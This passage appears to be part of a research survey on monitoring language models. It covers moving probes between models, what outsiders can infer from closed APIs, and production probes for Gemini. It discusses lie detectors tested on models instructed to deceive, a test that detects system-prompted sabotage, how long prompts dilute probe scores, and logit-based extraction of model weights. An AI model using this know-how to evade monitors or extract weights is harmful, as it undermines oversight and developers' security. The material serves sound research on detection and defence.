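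Chen and colleagues applied probes trained on Pythia-70m, a very small research model, to the larger Pythia-160m without retraining them. Their average accuracy over eight classification tasks was similar to that of probes trained on the larger model. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) moved a probe for positive or negative sentiment from Pythia-70m to Pythia-410m, using 2,000 unlabelled pairs of states. The moved probe had an AUROC of 0.875, compared with 0.885 for a probe trained with labels on Pythia-410m.

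All of these models belong to one family and were trained on the same data, which is the easiest case. Chen and colleagues also worked within families when they stitched GPT-2 and Gemma-2 models, and they left pairs from different families to future work. Even within a family, the conversion loses information. When Gemma-2-9B continued the computation from converted Gemma-2-2B states, its prediction loss (lower is better) was 3.28, worse than either model's loss on its own (2.36 and 2.52).

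### Describing a state by its similarity to anchors

Stitching needs a new map for every pair of models. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, avoid this by describing each state in terms that don't depend on a model's own coordinates. They choose a fixed set of inputs, called anchors, and run them through every model. The relative representation of an input x is the list of cosines between its state and the states of the k anchors:

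r(x) = (cos(h(x), h(anchor 1)), …, cos(h(x), h(anchor k)))

The table applies this to the two toy models, with invented states for two anchors.

| | State in the first model | State in the second model | Cosines with anchors 1 and 2, in both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | |
| Anchor 2 | (0, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 0) | |
| First answer | (2.0, −1.0, 0.5) | (−1.0, 0.5, 2.0) | 0.87, −0.15 |
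| Second answer | (−1.0, 1.0, 1.5) | (1.0, 1.5, −1.0) | −0.49, 0.86 |

For the first answer and anchor 1, the dot product is 2.0 in either model and the lengths are 2.29 and 1, so the cosine is 2.0/2.29 ≈ 0.87. A probe on the two cosines, r₁ and r₂, such as p = sigmoid(2r₁ − 2r₂), gives 0.89 for the first answer and 0.06 for the second, whichever model the states come from. The models could also differ in width, because the list of cosines always has k entries.

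Cosines stay the same when a model's states are rotated, mirrored or rescaled together, but not when they are shifted. If the second model added (3, 0, 0) to every state, the second answer's cosine with anchor 1 would rise from −0.49 to 0.79. The method therefore assumes that trained models place the same inputs at roughly the same angles to one another. Moschella and colleagues found that this held fairly well for FastText and Word2Vec, two sets of word vectors trained on different data. With 300 anchors, the closest match to a word in the other set was usually the word itself, while with raw coordinates it almost never was.

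### Tests between language models

Bakker and Louizos (2026) applied the idea to probes in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*. They used the angle instead of its cosine, and they joined the states from all layers into one vector before measuring the angle. That vector has 131,072 numbers for Llama-3.1-8B and 100,352 for Qwen2.5-7B, but with 300 anchors each becomes a list of 300 angles. Joining the layers also removes the need to match layers between models, which is difficult because Qwen's signal peaks later than Llama's.

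Their most direct comparison is between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, where a raw probe from one model can at least be run on the other. On multiple-choice questions, raw probes had an average AUROC of 0.480 on the other model, no better than guessing, and anchored probes averaged 0.940. These averages cover both directions and six question sets, but they also combine two tasks of very different difficulty. In the easier task, the probe predicts which option the model is about to choose, which anyone can find out by letting the model answer. Anchored probes averaged 0.99 on this task. On the harder task, predicting which option is correct, raw probes averaged 0.44 and anchored probes averaged 0.89.

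The same pair did less well on harmful replies. The raw probes averaged 0.497. The anchored ones scored between 0.824 and 0.895 in three of four cases, but in the fourth, a probe moved from Mistral to Llama scored 0.429, which is worse than guessing.

Bakker and Louizos also tested larger groups of models. For the questions and the harmful replies, they used six models with 3 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The prompts for the reply tasks came from BeaverTails and Toxic-chat, and the labels came from Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. The mathematics task used four models with up to 12 billion parameters. In that task, the probe used the first 128 tokens of a solution to predict whether the final answer would be right.

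| Task | Raw probe, same model | Anchored probe, same model | Anchored probe, moved | Moved, best source chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct option, TruthfulQA | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.725 | 0.731 |
| Correct option, MMLU | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.959 | 0.962 |
| Correct option, SciQ | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.992 | 0.993 |
| Unsafe reply, BeaverTails | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.811 | 0.864 |
| Unsafe reply, Toxic-chat | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.816 | 0.836 |
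| Correct solution, MATH-500 | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.752 | 0.780 |

The table uses the two-option versions of the question sets. For the last column, the researchers tested each available probe on the other labelled models and moved the best-performing one to the target model. They did not use any labels from the target model to choose the probe.

Describing states by angles barely reduces the probe's performance on the original model, as the first two columns show. Moving the probe reduces performance slightly on MMLU and SciQ and a great deal on TruthfulQA. Bakker and Louizos report that moved probes keep at least 85% of the AUROC above chance, but this is an average within each type of task. The figure is 81% on BeaverTails and 59% on two-option TruthfulQA. The loss is greater than the AUROC suggests for a monitor that may flag only a tenth of harmless replies. Under that limit, BeaverTails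 probes caught 82% of unsafe replies on their own model and 64% when moved from the best source model.

Model family has little effect on how well a probe transfers. On the unsafe-reply tasks, probes averaged 0.849 between models of the same family and 0.808 between different families, and similarity in size made no difference. The direction of transfer mattered more. Probes trained on Mistral averaged only 0.664 on other models, while probes from other models averaged 0.844 on Mistral. On a larger set of MMLU questions, a probe trained on a 1B Llama model scored 0.948 on a 70B one, close to the larger model's own probe (0.960). But a probe moved from the 70B model to the 1B model scored 0.505.

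Moved probes gave mixed results on three models from families outside the original groups. They did well on the multiple-choice questions for all three. On Toxic-chat they scored 0.876 for OLMo-3-7B, 0.726 for Gemma-3-12B and 0.669 for GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight mixture of experts from OpenAI. The BeaverTails results for these models are too noisy to use, because as few as 1% of the replies were unsafe. On mathematics, moved probes scored about 0.52 on GPT-OSS, while a probe trained on GPT-OSS itself reached 0.785, so the model's states contained information that the moved probes did not detect. Bakker and Louizos can't tell whether the mixture-of-experts design caused this.

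### Shared structure or shared text

If a probe still works after being moved from one model to another, the two models arrange some inputs in similar ways. This isn't enough to show that they share an internal sign of knowing, lying or being about to fail, because the probe's success at detecting each of these has a simpler explanation.

On the multiple-choice questions, the moved probe may simply detect which option the target model favours. It would then find the correct option wherever the target is usually right, which matches the results. The six models answered 96% of the SciQ questions correctly, 87% of the MMLU questions and 69% of the TruthfulQA questions, and the moved probes' scores followed the same order. Across all combinations of target and question set, the rank correlation between the target's accuracy and the moved probes' AUROC was 0.976. Llama-3.2-3B got only 56% of the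 TruthfulQA questions right, and probes from other models averaged 0.464 on it. Bakker and Louizos take this to mean that probes move badly to weak models, but it is also compatible with the probes detecting the option the target favours. Comparing the moved probes with the target's own probabilities for each letter would help to distinguish these explanations.

Whether a reply is unsafe depends on its wording, and Llama Guard classified replies from their text. Two models that both represent the topic of a text will therefore both contain information about whether it is unsafe, even if they have nothing else in common. In mathematics, the probe may be estimating how hard the problem is, which would also transfer between models because they tend to fail on the same problems.

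Another result shows directly that the models share geometry. Bakker and Louizos hid the identity of 600 anchors and tried to match them between two models using only the distances among the anchors within each model. They matched 20.7% correctly, compared with 0.16% by chance. The match rate was higher within model families (21% and 47% on the two datasets) than between them (10% and 5%). So the models organise prompts alike, but two good search engines would also put similar prompts close together. A useful control would be to build the anchored description from a plain text-embedding model and test the same probe on it.

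### Moving a lie detector

Lies are the most important case for safety, but there is little evidence that probes for them transfer between models. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) tested three small models from different families: Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini (3.8B) and SmolLM2-1.7B. Each model answered questions about 24 facts, once honestly and once under an instruction to play a fiction game in which the true answer is wrong. Nyoma described each internal state at 65% of the model's depth by its cosines with 48 neutral anchor prompts. A probe was trained on each model to separate honest answers from lies, then tested on the other two. The six scores ranged from 0.87 to 0.98, with a mean of 0.933. Because there were so few facts, each score has a standard error of about 0.04.

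The lie prompts were longer than the honest ones, so a probe could have detected length. Nyoma padded the honest prompts with filler until the lengths matched. Probes moved between Qwen and SmolLM2 still scored 0.87 to 0.90, but results involving Phi-3 collapsed or reversed. The score from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0, so the probe ranked almost every honest answer as more deceptive than almost every lie. The filler changed Phi-3's internal states unusually strongly, so the padding itself may have caused the failure. Nyoma leaves the question open for that model. The mean of 0.933 shouldn't be quoted without this result.

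Even at equal length, the prompts differ in that only one mentions a fiction game. In a harder test, Nyoma trained probes on the fiction game and tested them on a bluffing game, and vice versa. When both the game and the model changed, the mean was 0.821. This rules out a probe that depends on one exact wording. But both games instruct the model to say something false, so the probe may again be detecting the instruction instead of the lie. Another reason for caution is an experiment on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Adding the difference between its lying and honest states to an honest run never produced a plausible lie in eight attempts, and subtracting it from a lying run never restored the truth.

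### From a base model to its successors

A probe is easier to move when one model was trained from the other. Developers make a chat model by training a base model further, and a distilled model by training a base model on text written by a stronger one. In both cases the new model starts from the base model's weights and keeps its width and layers, so a raw probe can be used on it without anchors or a map. It is uncertain how much the further training has shifted the model's internal states.

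Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested this with four base models. He trained probes to recognise harmful requests using the 450 prompts of XSTest, a test set in which safe and unsafe prompts contain the same alarming words ("How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?"). He then applied each probe unchanged to the base model's chat version and to a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. For each model, he also computed the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one, and measured the angle between the base model's direction and that of each derived version.

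| Base model | AUROC on base model | Change on distilled model | Angle | Change on chat model | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | −0.003 | 34.9° | −0.006 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | −0.011 | 35.1° | +0.017 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | +0.003 | 31.2° | +0.027 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | +0.010 | 30.5° | +0.006 | 17.1° |

These changes make the probes look slightly better than they are, because harmful requests were easier to detect in every successor than in its base model. The moved probes scored 0.006 to 0.033 lower than probes trained on the successors themselves, which is still a small loss for a turn of up to 35°. If safe and unsafe prompts formed two round clouds of equal size, a turn of θ would reduce the distance between them along the probe's direction to cos θ of its original value, or 82% at 35.1°. For the distilled Llama, whose own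 probe scores 0.930, this predicts a score of 0.886 for the moved probe, which actually scored 0.897. Some of the turn is evidently in directions that the probe ignores.

Tsatsos also tested how much of this comes from the text alone. A classifier that saw only the characters of each prompt scored 0.728 on XSTest, well below the base probes' 0.878 to 0.931. On OR-Bench, a set of prompts written by other people, the classifier scored 0.640 and the probes scored 0.669 to 0.840. Before the move to the distilled models, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless OR-Bench requests that sound dangerous. After the move they flagged 38% to 68%, although their AUROC on OR-Bench changed by at most 0.042. A moved probe can therefore rank prompts about as well as before and still need a new threshold.

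Other probes survive further training less well. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes for four properties on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B chat models, then changed the models in twelve ways. Compressing the weights did little harm. Fine-tuning, which adjusted a small set of added weights, lowered AUROC by at least 0.05 in 43% of cases, and in 54% when the model was also compressed. Results varied widely by property, with losses of at least 0.05 in 57% of all cases for personal information probes but only 8% for probes trained on XSTest. Tsatsos used XSTest too, so his probes may be the kind that survives best. He also chose a good layer for each test, whereas Duan counted results from six fixed layers.

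Most of the damage in Duan's experiments was reversible. In a separate set of tests, realigning the updated model's states with the original ones restored all 111 probes that needed repair, without new labels. The information had stayed in the model but moved away from the direction the probes were using.

### The target's internal states

Each of these methods requires internal states from the target model. Stitching needs them to fit the map, and relative representations need them for every anchor. A probe moved from a base model to its successor needs no such preparation, but like the others it needs the target's state for each input it is to judge. A closed model's API returns none of these. (Outsiders can give a closed model's text to an open-weight observer model and probe that, but the states then belong to the observer.)

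A movable probe could reduce the work once a developer has agreed to cooperate. An auditor could train it on open-weight models, bring it with its anchors, and have it run on the developer's premises. The developer would run a few hundred anchor prompts through the model but would not have to collect labelled examples for training.

The auditor would still need labelled examples from the target to check that the probe works there. Bakker and Louizos looked for a warning sign that needs no labels, such as how closely the distances among the anchors agree between two models, but found none that reliably predicted whether a probe would work well on the target. A probe moved to GPT-OSS for the mathematics task would have returned scores that looked plausible but were nearly useless. An auditor can grade a closed model's answers through its API, but needs the developer to supply the probe's scores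 for comparison. The targets in these studies were all open-weight models with at most 70 billion weights, so it is untested whether probes move as well to the much larger closed models that auditors most want to examine.

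## What outsiders can infer from a closed model's outputs

Outsiders who can't see a closed model's internal states have only what its API returns, which is text and sometimes log-probabilities. They can ask the same question many times and compare the answers, ask follow-up questions and train a classifier on the replies, or run the text through an open-weight model and probe that model instead. These methods can find errors, but they provide much less evidence about what the closed model computed when it made them.

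### What the APIs return

OpenAI's newest flagship, GPT-6 Astra, returns less information than some of the company's older models did. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), the model, released on 3 September 2026, doesn't support log-probabilities, and users can't set the temperature or switch reasoning off.

For older models, the best evidence comes from users of OpenAI's developer forum. In *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a user gives a working request for the 20 most probable tokens at each position from GPT-4.1 nano. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user got log-probabilities from both models after setting the reasoning effort to "none", but not when also asking for output in a fixed format. By the end of March 2026, there was another thread titled *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, in which a reply quotes the error message that users should expect from the GPT-5 series. On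 Google's forum, a reply in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs* says that Gemini doesn't return log-probabilities through the interface that imitates OpenAI's. The reply doesn't establish what Google's own, separate interface returns.

| Model | Log-probabilities | As of | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, through the OpenAI-compatible interface | No | December 2025 | Forum reply |
| GPT-4.1 nano | Yes, top 20 tokens | January 2026 | User's request |
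| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, reasoning off | Yes, except with a fixed output format | January 2026 | User's test |
| GPT-5 series, reasoning on | No | March 2026 | Error message |
| GPT-6 Astra | No | September 2026 | OpenAI's changelog |

OpenAI doesn't offer access to internal states or to the full reasoning in readable form. Its *GPT-6 Astra* page lists text as the model's only kind of output. OpenAI's API reference includes a setting for a summary of the reasoning. *openai responses options*, code from a library for calling the API, includes an option to receive the reasoning encrypted, so the user can't read it.

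These restrictions rule out some of the methods described earlier. Hollinsworth and colleagues, for instance, detected lies about as well with log-probabilities as with a probe, but an outsider can't repeat their test on GPT-6 Astra.

### What a full list of scores would reveal

Developers have a reason to withhold these numbers. A language model's last step multiplies its final internal state h by a matrix W to get a logit for every token in the vocabulary:

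z = W h

If h has d entries and the vocabulary has v tokens, W has v rows and d columns. In the 7B version of Meta's original LLaMA, d is 4,096 and v is 32,000. The list z is much longer than h, but it can't vary in more than d independent ways.

Take a toy model with d = 2 and v = 4, and let the rows of W be (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). Three prompts might give these states and logits:

| State h | Logits z |
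|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (2, 1, 3, 3) |
| (1, 3) | (1, 3, 4, −1) |
| (3, 4) | (3, 4, 7, 2) |

The third list is the sum of the first two. Any further prompt also gives a combination of those two lists, so the number of independent lists, called the rank, stays at 2. Someone who could see all the logits could therefore find the model's width by counting the independent lists.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that this worked on commercial models. The APIs of the time returned only a few log-probabilities per token, but the researchers could use other settings to work out the rest. They found widths of 1,024 and 2,048 for OpenAI's ada and babbage models and recovered W for both, up to a change of coordinates, for less than $20. They also found the widths of two GPT-3.5 models, which OpenAI confirmed but asked them not to publish. In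 *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently estimated a width of about 4,096 for one version of GPT-3.5. After Carlini and colleagues reported the weakness, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make such extraction harder or more expensive.

A full list of logits would also be nearly as useful for probing as the last internal state. The unknown change of coordinates, G, cancels out:

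W h = (W G)(G⁻¹ h)

An outsider who has recovered W G can compute G⁻¹h from the logits. A linear probe with weights w on h gives the same score as one with weights Gᵀw on G⁻¹h, so the outsider can train the second probe without knowing G. Log-probabilities would work almost as well, since softmax removes only a constant shared by all tokens. Lee and colleagues' hallucination probes did only slightly worse on the last layer than on the best one, so an outsider with full logits would lose little accuracy.

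Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial API that returned the full list of logits. Twenty values from a vocabulary of about 100,000 can't determine thousands of entries in h. Carlini and colleagues also saw no obvious way to use the logits to recover earlier layers, because the steps before the last layer aren't linear. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) shows that a bottleneck just beneath the last layer can leave a trace in the outputs, but this trace reflects the model's structure, not its internal state for a particular answer.

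### Asking the same question repeatedly

The simplest substitute for internal signals requires only the model's text. If a model gives conflicting answers to the same question, at least one is wrong. SelfCheckGPT (Manakul et al., 2023) extends this to longer answers by checking each sentence against other answers to the same prompt.

Differences in wording can look like disagreement. Semantic entropy, from work by Kuhn and colleagues in the same year, deals with this by grouping answers that mean the same thing before measuring how spread out they are:

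H = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the share of answers in each group. Suppose a model is asked ten times for the capital of Australia and answers "Canberra" four times, "The city of Canberra" twice and "Sydney" four times. Treated as three different answers, these have an entropy of 1.05. Grouping the two correct versions together gives shares of 0.6 and 0.4 and lowers the entropy to 0.67. Ten identical answers have an entropy of zero.

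*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) compared semantic entropy with probes on two Llama models. In the long answers, the detectors had to find invented entities such as names, dates and citations. The table gives AUROC. Token entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next token, so it requires access to next-token probabilities.

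| Test set | Model | Semantic entropy | Token entropy | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long answers) | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.719 | 0.742 | 0.854 |
| | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.714 | 0.712 | 0.867 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.654 | 0.665 | 0.856 |
| | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.604 | 0.647 | 0.873 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.910 | 0.938 | 0.918 |
| | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.810 | 0.842 | 0.948 |
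| MATH (mathematics problems) | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.852 | 0.782 | 0.845 |
| | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.793 | 0.689 | 0.864 |

For the 8B model, an outsider who has only repeated answers would do about as well as the probe on trivia and mathematics. On long answers, the probe scores 0.13 to 0.27 higher. Long answers to the same prompt often mention different facts, so disagreement between them is probably weaker evidence about any single fact.

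Some of the probe's lead over the entropy measures comes from its training on about 25,000 labelled responses, since the entropy measures used no labels. Gekhman and colleagues' comparison of internal and external scores had the same imbalance.

Repeated sampling also can't detect an error that the model makes every time. If a model is asked for the capital of Australia ten times and always answers "Sydney", its answers have an entropy of zero, just as they would if it always answered "Canberra", the correct answer.

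### Follow-up questions as a substitute for internal states

Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, make up for the missing labels by training a classifier on a model's replies. After the model has answered a question, they ask it about 50 more, such as whether it thinks its answer is correct or whether it can explain it. They record the probability of "yes" for each, which gives a vector z of about 50 numbers, and add a few other confidence scores. The classifier is the same as a linear probe, with z in place of the internal state:

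p = sigmoid(β·z + b)

With three follow-up questions, z = (0.9, 0.3, 0.6), β = (2, −1, 1) and b = −1, the classifier gives a probability of sigmoid(1.1) ≈ 0.75 that the original answer is correct. The replies don't have to be truthful for this to work. If a model says "yes" to a question more often after wrong answers, β gets a negative entry for that question.

Unlike most of the studies discussed so far, this one includes closed models. The table shows each method's AUROC for predicting whether each of two older OpenAI models had solved a school mathematics problem (GSM8K) or a programming problem (CodeContests).

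| Task | Model | Agreement of 10 answers | Semantic entropy | One confidence question | All follow-up questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | GPT-3.5 | 0.523 | 0.750 | 0.453 | 0.775 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 0.501 | 0.555 | 0.547 | 0.732 |
| CodeContests | GPT-3.5 | 0.504 | 0.535 | 0.424 | 0.680 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 0.500 | 0.560 | 0.522 | 0.792 |

Asking a model 50 follow-up questions predicts fairly well whether its answer is correct, whereas just asking whether it is confident is nearly useless. On open-weight Llama 3 models, Sam and colleagues could also train a probe on the internal state at the last token, and the follow-up questions often predicted correct answers as well as the probe or better. Gekhman and colleagues' study did not compare a trained probe with a classifier trained on outputs, and this result comes close to doing so. It suggests that some of what looks hidden in internal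 states can be learned by asking the model enough questions. But a better choice of layer or regularisation for the probe might reverse some of these results.

The follow-up classifier also generalized better to new data. When Sam and colleagues trained on one question set and tested on another with Llama 3 70B, it scored 0.896 and 0.793 in the two directions, while the internal-state classifier scored 0.490 and 0.497. The follow-up classifier has about 50 inputs rather than thousands, which leaves it less room to overfit. In the second direction, however, the confidence question alone scored 0.782, so the other questions added only 0.011.

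They also tested whether follow-up questions reveal a hidden instruction to sabotage. Some copies of the two OpenAI models had a system prompt telling them to answer questions wrongly or put bugs in code, and others had a helpful one. The classifier identified the sabotaged copies with 87% and 93% accuracy on questions, and 99% and 100% on code. The system prompt was still in place during the follow-up questions, so the classifier, like the probes for instructed lies, may have detected the instruction rather than its effect on the answer.

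When an API withholds log-probabilities, an outsider can ask each follow-up question k times and use the share of "yes" replies as an estimate. If the true probability is 0.7, ten repetitions give a standard error of 0.14. Sam and colleagues simulated this for GPT-3.5 by drawing samples from its reported probabilities, and AUROC fell by less than 0.02. In their theory, however, k has to grow faster than the square root of the number of training examples for the classifier to approach the one trained on exact probabilities. Asking 50 questions ten times each also adds 500 replies for every answer checked.

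Reasoning models could be harder to study from their outputs. If GPT-6 Astra reaches the same "yes" or "no" every time after reasoning, its replies contain less information than the probabilities Sam and colleagues used.

### Probing a second model

An outsider can also give the closed model's text to an open-weight observer model, record the observer's internal states and apply a probe to them. This differs from moving a probe between models because it does not use the closed model's own internal states.

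Obeso and colleagues used five open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. They trained a probe on each model's own long answers and used it to judge the others' answers. The AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of the score on the model's own text. Models from different families did nearly as well as the model that had written the text, so most of the signal seems to be something any capable model can extract from it.

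In this test, however, Obeso and colleagues trained small sets of added weights in the observer's layers along with the probe, which partly turned the observer into a specialised detector. They also used Claude 4 Sonnet with web search to label the entities. In a test with planted errors, this labelling process found 81% of the errors but wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

Larger observers did better, and every observer did worse on text from larger generators. This is the most worrying result for anyone who wants to check a closed frontier model, because the closed models of most interest are probably larger than any observer an outsider can easily run. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a large model may state correct facts that a smaller observer hasn't learned and so can't confirm. Even on a model's own text, the best probes detected only about 70% of invented entities at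 a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of genuine ones.

Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, make the stronger claim that an observer can match or beat the generator's own internal states at detecting the exact token where a hallucination begins. They generated text with TinyLlama (1.1B), SmolLM2 (1.7B) and Mistral-7B, but used only the last two as generators in the tests with observers. For each model that supplied internal states, they chose the five attention modules and five MLPs whose average states differed most between factual and hallucinated text. They joined these states into one vector per token and trained several classifiers on these vectors.

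Few tokens begin a hallucination, so AUROC would make a classifier look better than it is. Gupta and Buscaldi therefore mainly use the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC). Precision is the share of flagged tokens that do begin a hallucination, and recall is the share of such tokens that the classifier flags. Random guessing scores about as high as the share of these tokens in the data, or 0.024 when SmolLM2 generates the text. A classifier using SmolLM2's own internal states scored 0.362, and one using the states of Gemma 2 2B scored 0.471.

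Gemma 2 may simply be the more capable model. To check this, Gupta and Buscaldi also had the small SmolLM2 observe the much larger Mistral-7B:

| Classifier | Mistral's own states | SmolLM2's states |
|---|---|---|
| Small neural network, one token at a time | 0.172 | 0.130 |
| Sequence model | 0.205 | 0.193 |
| Sequence model with rules on label order | 0.172 | 0.227 |
| The same, with attention | 0.221 | 0.242 |
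| BERT, a larger text model, with rules on label order | 0.043 | 0.079 |
| Guessing | 0.005 | 0.005 |

The observer scores higher than Mistral in three rows and lower in two, and its best score is only 0.021 above Mistral's. Only 57 of the 11,914 tokens in the test set are first tokens. The precision and recall figures imply that the best classifier found 11 of the 57 from SmolLM2's states and 12 from Mistral's own. All the results come from a single random seed, as Gupta and Buscaldi acknowledge.

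The choice of layers could matter more than the choice of model. In a repeat of the SmolLM2 test with ten randomly chosen modules, the small neural network's PR-AUC rose from 0.330 to 0.380. A better selection of modules for Mistral might therefore raise its score above the observer's. The results support the conclusion that a small observer can be roughly as good as the generator at this task, for question answering and generators of up to 7B parameters. They don't show that observers are better in general.

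### The observer's view of the text

An observer's internal states depend only on the observer and the text it receives. Suppose one closed model writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney" by mistake, while another has the correct answer in its internal states but writes the same sentence to deceive. Given only that sentence, the observer computes the same states and gives the same score in both cases. A probe on the generator could in principle tell the two cases apart, but even a better observer could do so only if the surrounding text contained a clue.

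An observer model can expose an error in a closed model's output without showing what the closed model represented internally when it wrote the text. It may also miss errors that both models share. For example, an observer that associates Australia with Sydney is unlikely to react to a sentence that names Sydney as the country's capital. The observer also has no access to the closed model's hidden reasoning or system prompt.

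Repeated sampling and follow-up questions avoid part of this problem because the replies come from the model being studied. But they provide only outputs, and a model that deceives consistently could also answer the follow-up questions consistently.

*Masked by Consensus* found that other models can predict whether a model's answer is correct almost as well as the model's own internal states can, so lack of white-box access may not matter much for ordinary factual errors. It matters far more for questions about deception, which depend on whether the model had the correct answer internally.

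### Checking which model is answering

All these methods assume that the outsider knows which model produced the text. Many people buy access through resellers, who can save money by passing requests to a cheaper model. Sam and colleagues could distinguish different sizes of the same model almost perfectly using answers to follow-up questions. Finlayson and colleagues proposed using the restricted space of a model's logits as a signature, but APIs now tend to withhold the scores this requires.

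*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that uses only text and relies on facts at the edge of a model's knowledge. Most models agree on well-known facts, and a model's answers about very obscure ones change from one attempt to the next. The test uses questions between these extremes, to which a model keeps giving the same answer while other models give different ones. The answer may be wrong as long as it is stable, so the repeated errors that defeat consistency checks are useful here.

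The auditor first uses a trusted official route to have the model propose facts with numerical values, and keeps only the questions about them that the model answers consistently when the prompt or settings change. The auditor then asks these questions again to measure how often the model disagrees with itself, and takes the upper end of a 99% confidence bound on that rate as p₀. Finally, the auditor asks the reseller's model the same questions and counts the mismatches. If a mismatch rate of p₀ would produce that many mismatches less than 5% of the time, the test flags the reseller's model as different.

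Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a self-disagreement rate of 1.3%, or 3 of 224 answers. This gives a p₀ of about 4.4%, so the auditor should expect at most about 10 mismatches from an honest reseller, and 16 or more would count as evidence of a different model. One reseller failed with a mismatch rate of 13.4%, or about 30 answers, and another passed with 5.4%, or about 12.

Across 16 models from eight families, the test caught all 155 substitutions in which the replacement was cheaper or in the same price class, with no false alarms in 16 honest cases. A newer round in September 2026 added 28 honest cases, also without a false alarm. All 44 honest cases together are still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 7%, which is high for a test that could lead to an accusation of fraud. When honest resellers used different system prompts or temperatures, the four closest earlier methods raised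 between 6 and 29 false alarms in 30 trials, while the new test raised none. An audit of GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67, not counting the preparation of the questions.

A reseller could swap the model for only some requests. In simulations based on stored answers, two rounds of questions detected this 95% of the time once a budget model handled 15% to 34% of requests, depending on the pair of models. Substitutes of similar quality had to handle 22% to 55% of requests for the same detection rate.

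Fang and colleagues tested 28 models on six real reseller platforms and flagged seven, six of which were sold as Claude. On one platform, "Claude Opus 4.6" disagreed with the official answers 47.9% of the time, compared with 4.3% for the official route itself. Two of the seven were close to the threshold for flagging. Fang and colleagues treat a flag as a reason to investigate, because it shows that the answers differ but not why.

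The test also uses the official route as its standard, so it can't reveal what the developer is running under a given name. The developer can also change the model behind a name. OpenAI's changelog lists updates to "chat-latest" in June, August and October 2026, and the company plans to keep updating it. An outsider who has trained a follow-up classifier on one version has to recheck the classifier after each update.

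## Probes that developers run on their own closed models

A closed model's developer can run probes on it because the developer can read all its internal states. Many descriptions of probing say that it works only on open-weight models, but that limit applies only to outsiders. Google runs probes on versions of Gemini that the public uses, and Anthropic has tried a probe-based system on a month of Claude's real traffic. Both companies use probes to catch requests for help with cyberattacks or weapons. The studies described so far mostly tried to detect false or deceptive answers, which is a different task, so the companies' results only partly support those studies.

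### Flagging cyberattack requests to Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on using a probe to recognise prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with a cyberattack. This is difficult because many people ask nearly the same things for good reasons, such as a programmer who wants a security review or a student reading about a famous breach. The probe also has to avoid flagging ordinary coding questions.

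The probes read each token's internal state at a layer halfway through the model. Kramár and colleagues trained them on only 3,175 prompts, then tested them on prompts chosen to be different. The test sets included conversations that become malicious over several turns, known jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards), attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised as stories, and prompts of up to about a million tokens, the most that Gemini accepts.

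Nearly all real prompts are harmless, so Kramár and colleagues chose each probe's threshold mainly to avoid false alarms on ordinary prompts. They minimised a weighted average of the error rates, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on legitimate security questions.

### Why long prompts defeated the earlier probes

The simplest way to combine token scores into one prompt score is to average them. This fails when a short harmful request sits in a long harmless text. Suppose each harmless token scores −1, each of the 50 tokens in a harmful request scores 4, and the probe flags any prompt whose average is above 0. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is (50 × 4 − 50 × 1)/100 = 1.5, so the probe flags it. In a prompt of 100,000 tokens, the average is about −1, so the probe doesn't flag it.

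An attention probe gives more weight to the tokens it has learned to treat as relevant, but in a long enough prompt the other tokens still outweigh them. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, a token with 20,000 times the ordinary weight makes up only about 2% of the average.

Taking a maximum avoids the dilution. In the MultiMax probe of Kramár and colleagues, a small neural network first converts the state of each token j into a vector y_j. The probe then computes

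score = Σ_h max_j (v_h · y_j)

where each v_h is a learned list of weights. For every h, only the highest-scoring token counts, so the surrounding text can't lower the score. In the toy example the maximum is 4 at either length.

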